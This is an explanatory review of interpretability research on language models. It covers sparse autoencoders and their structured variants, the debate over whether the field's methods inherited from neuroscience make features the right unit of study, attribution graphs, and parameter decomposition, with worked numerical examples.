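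Lubana and colleagues measured this persistence in the activations of two language models. Combinations of the activations from the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. Some of that would be expected by chance, since 500 random vectors would account for a quarter of the variance in a space of 2,000 dimensions. But the activations had much more structure than an artificial signal whose statistics stayed constant over time. The number of dimensions they occupied grew steadily through a passage, which suggests that later tokens need more latents, although TopK uses the same number for every token.

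The proposed alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that an attention mechanism predicts from earlier tokens and a new part that a sparse code describes. On web text, its reconstruction error was 0.139, the same as a BatchTopK autoencoder's.

The two parts captured different information. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, then compared each with the codes on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. Standard autoencoders scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so their codes mostly reflect what changes from word to word. In 50 artificial stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events.

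Sentences such as "The old man the boat" were a harder test, because "man" looks like a noun at first but is the verb. The links between words in the predictable part matched the correct reading, while the standard latents matched the misleading one.

However, the predictable part is not sparse, and the method still assumes that what is new on each token is independent of what was new before. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. Like Karklin and Lewicki's model of images, the method applies the independence assumption to different variables.

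### Autoencoders with structure built in

Other designs add structure within a single token. Matching pursuit, an older sparse coding method, picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates a proof that the remainder is always perpendicular to the latent just chosen.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applies this method to concepts at different levels, such as animals and species. It assumes that directions at different levels are perpendicular, while those at the same level may overlap. Suppose an activation is the sum of the directions for "animal" and "dog", each of length 1, and the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.6 with the one for "dog".

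| | Animal | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the original activation | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Match after subtracting "dog" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second step leaves "animal" unchanged and removes the false evidence for "cat", which restores some of the explaining away that a standard encoder lacks. The procedure still doesn't account for "dog" and "animal" tending to occur together, because each choice depends only on the remainder.

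*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds a dependence between general and specific features into the network. A small top-level autoencoder represents general concepts, and each of these has its own smaller autoencoder for more specific ones. Only a few of the smaller autoencoders operate on any input, so a specific latent can be active only when the general one above it is. Matryoshka autoencoders have no such rule.

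Group penalties like the one in independent subspace analysis address curves more directly. If the two coordinates of a point on the circle form one group, and each can be negative, the penalty is 1 everywhere on the circle, so adding local latents does not lower it. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies this kind of block sparsity to visual concepts. The groups must be a suitable size, however, and a group that is too large could combine features that are separate in the model.

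*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every autoencoder has a limitation of this kind. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, while TopK autoencoders suit concepts that differ in angle and have about the same number of dimensions. Each may miss concepts that do not fit. Block-sparse autoencoders therefore provide no better evidence for blocks than standard autoencoders provide for single directions. Interventions like the one on character counts are more convincing because they test whether the model's behaviour depends on the proposed structure.

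### Sparse and readable without independence

Features that depend on one another can still be sparse and easy to read. For most counts, only about two of the ten character-count latents are active, and a weighted sum of the activations predicts the count with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in one sense, because each lies in a small flat subspace that the model adds to its other features. Hillar and Sommer proved that sparse coding can in principle recover a dictionary even when the coefficients are not independent.

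Bhalla and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders by arguing that if the reconstructions are accurate, the latents must preserve the shape of the activations, even when the prior is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues similarly treat the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, although describing the calculation through separate latents takes many more parts, which they call a "complexity tax".

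Their experience supports the defence. They first tried to understand line breaking without latents and made little progress, partly because they did not know that the model represents line width separately from the current count. They learned what to look for by studying the latents. But they recognized the curve only after testing the latents on text with known line lengths, and such a test is much harder for a concept that no one knows how to measure.

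## What interpretability inherited from neuroscience and whether features are the right unit

Some researchers doubt that features are the right thing to look for, because some features split, form curves or change with the random seed. One of these researchers is Lee Sharkey, who helped test sparse autoencoders at Conjecture in 2022. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) traces the search for features back to neuroscience. "Mech interp" is short for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts.

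### Two waves of interpretability

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the concepts, methods and standards that a field shares. In his account, researchers solve puzzles within a paradigm until too many failures accumulate, then go through a crisis and adopt a new one. People often call interpretability pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no paradigm yet. Sharkey argues that it has always had one, because it took almost everything from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the study of the mind through artificial neural networks).

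| Neuroscience | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Hubel and Wiesel looked for the stimuli that made a cell fire | Researchers collect the texts or images that activate a unit most |
| Researchers cool or burn tissue, or switch neurons on with light | Researchers set activations to zero or another value |
| Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to images | Researchers apply sparse coding to activations |
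| Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron for Jennifer Aniston | Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported one for Donald Trump in an artificial network |

Eric Ho of Goodfire, the interpretability company where Sharkey works, says in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that many people in the field came from computational neuroscience or cognitive science.

Sharkey divides the field's history into two "waves", or small paradigms within the larger one. The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021. Many people doubted that deep networks contained any structure a person could understand, so documenting some was a contribution. This wave reached a crisis over polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, and its researchers turned from neurons to dictionaries of directions. He thinks it reached a crisis in 2025, when Google DeepMind reported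 that sparse autoencoders had done poorly at detecting harmful requests. His list of unsolved problems includes splitting, absorption, the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, and uncertainty about what it means for a feature to span several layers or attention heads.

He finds the first crisis curious, because neuroscientists already knew about neurons with mixed selectivity. He dates the first observations to perhaps 1998, long before researchers found polysemantic neurons in deep networks. But neuroscientists explain mixed selectivity by the extra dimensions it gives a population of neurons, whereas the superposition hypothesis explains it by a shortage of neurons. Someone who knew the neuroscience would have expected mixed neurons in artificial networks, but they would not have learned from the work on mixed selectivity how to find the features.

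### Replies to Sharkey

In a reply to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a commenter with a background in neuroscience questions whether the inherited ideas belong to neuroscience. Most date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence overlapped more than they do now. The shared methods may also be weak evidence of inheritance, since nearly every science increases or decreases things to see what happens. The commenter also doubts that many theoretical advances in computational neuroscience between 1990 and 2020 contributed to interpretability, though Olshausen and Field's 1996 model is one clear exception.

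Another commenter objects that the history leaves out research on explainable machine learning, where people had already discussed many of the same weaknesses.

Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, agrees that the field's debt to neuroscience is unfortunate. Sharkey blames the slow progress of computational neuroscience on the difficulty of studying brains, but Shai suspects the framework itself is wrong. As weak evidence, he points out that researchers have for several years had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on, and the inherited approach has taken them only so far. Sharkey replies that current ideas are probably closer to the right framework than Shai thinks. He concedes that more knowledge of neuroscience would not have saved the field a huge amount of time.

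### Why artificial networks are easier to study

If brains are simply hard to observe, the same methods should work much better on artificial networks. Chris Olah set out the reasons in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay that lists six advantages over the neuroscientist:

1. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, without noise.
2. They know every connection and its exact strength. A complete map of a brain's connections would still lack the strengths.
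3. Many artificial neurons are copies with the same weights, so there are fewer to study.
4. Researchers can start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly activates a neuron. Whatever appears in the image is there because it increased the activation.
5. They can switch off any neuron or edit any connection.
6. Different groups can study the same network, whereas no two brains have the same neurons.

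For the third advantage, Olah compares about 150 million neurons in human V1 (well below Barlow's estimate of about a billion) with about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. A person could study 1,000 neurons one at a time. Language models probably have too many features for that, judging by the dictionaries with millions of latents. The fourth advantage is also weaker for language models, because researchers can't adjust a word gradually as they can a pixel.

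Olah later made the argument to neuroscientists in a keynote at Cosyne, the main conference on computational and systems neuroscience, in Lisbon. He spoke by video and asked the organizers not to post the talk online. An attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), places the talk on the first evening, which was 12 March 2026 according to Cosyne's *Attendee Guide* (2026). Olah argued that language models are no longer "just prediction machines" in any sense that limits their abilities, because predicting long texts well eventually requires some understanding. He described the dangers that worry him, said there were two to three years to influence AI's effects, and asked the audience to help. He also said that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand brains either.

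The account supports this reasoning but describes a cool reception, with applause for a hostile question. It attributes this to a split in the field, in which most people who wanted to study intelligent systems have left for AI research and those who remain want to understand animals and brains.

### When complete access is not enough

A test on a computer chip suggests that being able to record every part of a system isn't enough to understand it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers already knew how the chip worked, and Jonas and Kording could record all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran three video games.

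"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip, removing one transistor at a time to see which games would still start. Some removals stopped only one game. A researcher might label one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though it takes part in a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that only one game happens to need. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but this gave little insight into how the chip produced the picture. The methods found real regularities without revealing how the chip processes information.

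A chip may be an unfair test of neuroscience's methods. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that development and learning have to change a brain gradually, because they can't completely reorganize one part without disrupting the rest. This gradual process seems to tie internal activity closely to the environment, so it makes sense to match neurons, but not transistors, to things in the world. Training also changes an artificial network in many small steps, so if the argument is right, methods that failed on the chip could still work on a language model.

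Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested one such method on networks that classify images. They measured a unit's selectivity with an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A "cat neuron" that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Removing such highly selective units did not harm the network most, and selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell when the researchers removed a unit.

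Other units may have carried the same information, and overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that removing one unit could greatly harm the recognition of a few classes while hardly changing overall accuracy. The experiments also tested only single units, and the second wave has since moved on to directions. They still give reason for caution about labels, because people can identify what activates a unit without learning what the network uses it for. The same caution applies to a latent described only from the texts that activate it.

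### Knowledge without a feature for it

Lewis Smith's essay of 2024, the source of the example with three colours and three shapes, takes the doubt further. Smith separates three assumptions that are easy to confuse:

- **Weak linear representation:** a network represents many of the variables it uses as directions in its activation space.
- **Strong linear representation:** it represents all of them in this way, so its whole computation consists of operations on such directions.
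- **Monosemanticity:** each of these directions stands for something that a person can understand in isolation.

He considers the first well supported, but finding many examples of it is not strong evidence for the second. The third could be false even if the other two were true. A program that repeats an operation needs a variable to count the repetitions, and a network might use a direction to keep a similar count. The count need not correspond to anything in the input or output, so reading the texts that activate the direction would reveal no pattern. To understand the direction, one would have to understand the procedure that uses it.

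If the strong assumption and monosemanticity were both true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model, and researchers could check each entry for danger. Smith thinks that few people would defend this view when it is put so plainly, but that some research plans depend on it.

His main objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it encodes the rule, as a formula in a spreadsheet does. It represents the rule tacitly if it behaves according to the rule but no part encodes it. For example, a bacterium's many separate behaviours together promote its reproduction, but no part of the bacterium encodes that goal.

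Dennett argues that some knowledge has to be tacit. If we explain how a player moves a knight by saying that the player looks up an internal rule and applies it to an internal chessboard, we then have to explain how the player applies the rule to that board, which is much the same problem. The explanation must eventually reach parts that simply behave correctly. Smith makes a similar point about a feature for Arabic. Finding the feature shows where the model stores the result, but not whether the model identified the language by its alphabet or its grammar.

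Smith also gives the example of AlphaZero, which plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it chooses a move because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no place inside it that holds the reasons. Language models have no built-in search of this kind, as he acknowledges. The example shows only that a system's choices can reflect knowledge for which it has no feature.

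The population view of the brain is related to this argument but differs from it, because a pattern across many neurons is still an explicit representation if the concept can be recovered from it with a weighted sum. The dynamical account of motor cortex is closer to Dennett's view. In the rotation described earlier, ω sets how fast the activity turns. No single activation vector contains ω, because activity could pass through any point on the circle at any speed. ω depends on the connections between neurons, so an observer could find it only by studying those connections or by watching the activity change.

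One commenter asked how anyone could tell whether a model lacks a feature or has one that people can't interpret. Smith suggested looking for structures that clearly affect the computation but don't fit a set of separate directions, such as the circles for days and months. Gupta and colleagues have since weakened that example by finding that the circle for days behaves more like seven separate states. The curve for character counts is a better example, because Claude 3.5 Haiku computes with positions along it. The curve is evidence against the idea that features are single directions, but it isn't an example of tacit knowledge because it is still an explicit representation.

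### The strongest case for features

Defenders of features can answer that some explanations built from them make correct predictions. Much of this evidence comes from attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. These graphs use transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to predict a layer's output from its input through a few active latents. Each node in a graph is a latent that was active on a particular prompt, and each link measures how much one latent contributed to another:

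contribution = (activation of the earlier latent) × (overlap between its output direction and the later latent's input weights)

If the earlier latent has an activation of 2 and the overlap is 0.7, it adds 1.4 to the later latent's input. The contributions simply add because the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which combined with others for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California taken from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Nobody could have learned from the inputs and outputs alone that the model used a representation of Texas as an intermediate step.

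Two earlier results support the same conclusion. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge latent in a public version of Claude, and the model turned every conversation towards the bridge. Gurnee and colleagues used their account of line breaking to find characters that disrupted it. These interventions answer part of the criticism based on Morcos's experiments, because they test what a representation does as well as what activates it.

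The evidence is limited to the cases researchers could explain. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graphs also do not show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Even when intervening on a direction has the expected effect, a different dictionary might describe the same computation equally well.

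### Taking apart the parameters instead

Sharkey and his colleagues look for the basic units in a network's parameters, the numbers set by training that determine how one activation leads to the next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares parameters to a compiled computer program, so activations would correspond to the contents of its memory as it runs. Goodfire objects that dictionary methods treat each layer's parameters as a black box and so reveal more about the structure of the data than about the computation. Parameters are also a natural place to look for tacit knowledge, since they can contain a rule that doesn't appear in any activation vector.

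The method, parameter decomposition, writes the parameters as a sum of components. Sharkey lists three aims:

- **Faithful:** the components add up to the network's actual parameters.
- **Minimal:** as few components as possible are needed for any one input.
- **Simple:** each component involves as little machinery as possible.

A component that meets these aims may be one of the network's mechanisms. A feature is then any property of the input that makes a particular mechanism necessary, which gives Sharkey the definition he found missing.

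To illustrate the aims, suppose a layer turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1). The table gives two ways to split the layer's weights into a pair of components, each reading one input direction and writing to one output direction.

| Input | Correct output | Contributions in split A | Contributions in split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
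| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 0) |

Both splits are faithful, and their components are equally simple. Minimality favours split A because it needs one component for each input, while split B needs two for the first input.

Faithfulness also makes it harder to learn a separate component for every combination. In Smith's example, the activations for a red triangle and a blue square add up to the same vector as those for a red square and a blue triangle. A component of this simple kind that contributes nothing for the blue square, the red square and the blue triangle must also contribute nothing for the red triangle, so no such component can respond only to red triangles. A sparse autoencoder's latent can, because its ReLU outputs zero for inputs below a threshold.

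### What parameter decomposition has achieved

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of the method. The method largely found the right components in small artificial networks with known mechanisms, but Apollo Research reported that it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. It also estimated each component's importance from gradients, which often poorly predict the effect of removing that component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these estimates with random removals and also tested the method on small networks with known mechanisms.

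Random removals can miss components that cancel each other out. Suppose the correct output for some input is 5, and 200 other components also contribute, 100 adding 0.1 each and 100 subtracting 0.1 each. Removing all 200 leaves the output at 5, so they seem unnecessary. Multiplying each contribution by its own random number between 0 and 1 typically changes the output by only about 0.4. But removing only the 100 that subtract raises the output to 15.

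Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore train against an adversary that looks for the most harmful combination of components to remove. A component counts as unnecessary for an input only if the output survives when that component is removed along with any combination of other unnecessary ones. In a May 2026 post, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers argue that their results cast doubt on most other methods for finding which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

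Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Compared with transcoders, the resulting parts were about as interpretable, split less, and gave a better balance between sparsity and accuracy under standard training. The method also worked on attention layers, which have been difficult for dictionary methods. Many of the parts in these layers spanned several attention heads. One pair, for example, detected "it" together with a linking verb such as "is". Finally, they edited the parameters by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions, and the change was predictable.

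Shai doubts that this is a new approach. He rewrote part of Sharkey's post to promote "Activation Decomposition", changing little except the name, and asked why decomposing parameters should be so different from decomposing activations. Sharkey agrees that his method keeps most of the second wave's ideas. One is sparsity, since minimality again assumes that only a few elements matter for each input. Its aims also don't require a component to have a meaning people can name, so researchers still have to judge that afterwards. The main difference is that components must add up to the network's actual weights, whereas a dictionary can grow without limit.

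Other commenters question how much that constraint achieves. One asks what happens if researchers can explain many small components but are left with a large one they can't. Bushnaq and colleagues include an extra component for whatever the others miss, so a sum that matches the parameters exactly does not guarantee a complete explanation. Another commenter imagines two unrelated mechanisms needing the full strength of the same weight. If the weight is 1, two components of 1 each would add up to 2. The shared weight could become a third component that both mechanisms use, but with enough overlap, the only component left might be the whole network.

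The researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but their model has about a hundredth of the parameters of the original 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the hand edit is a single proof of concept. Attribution graphs have gaps, but they have already led to correct predictions about a commercial model.
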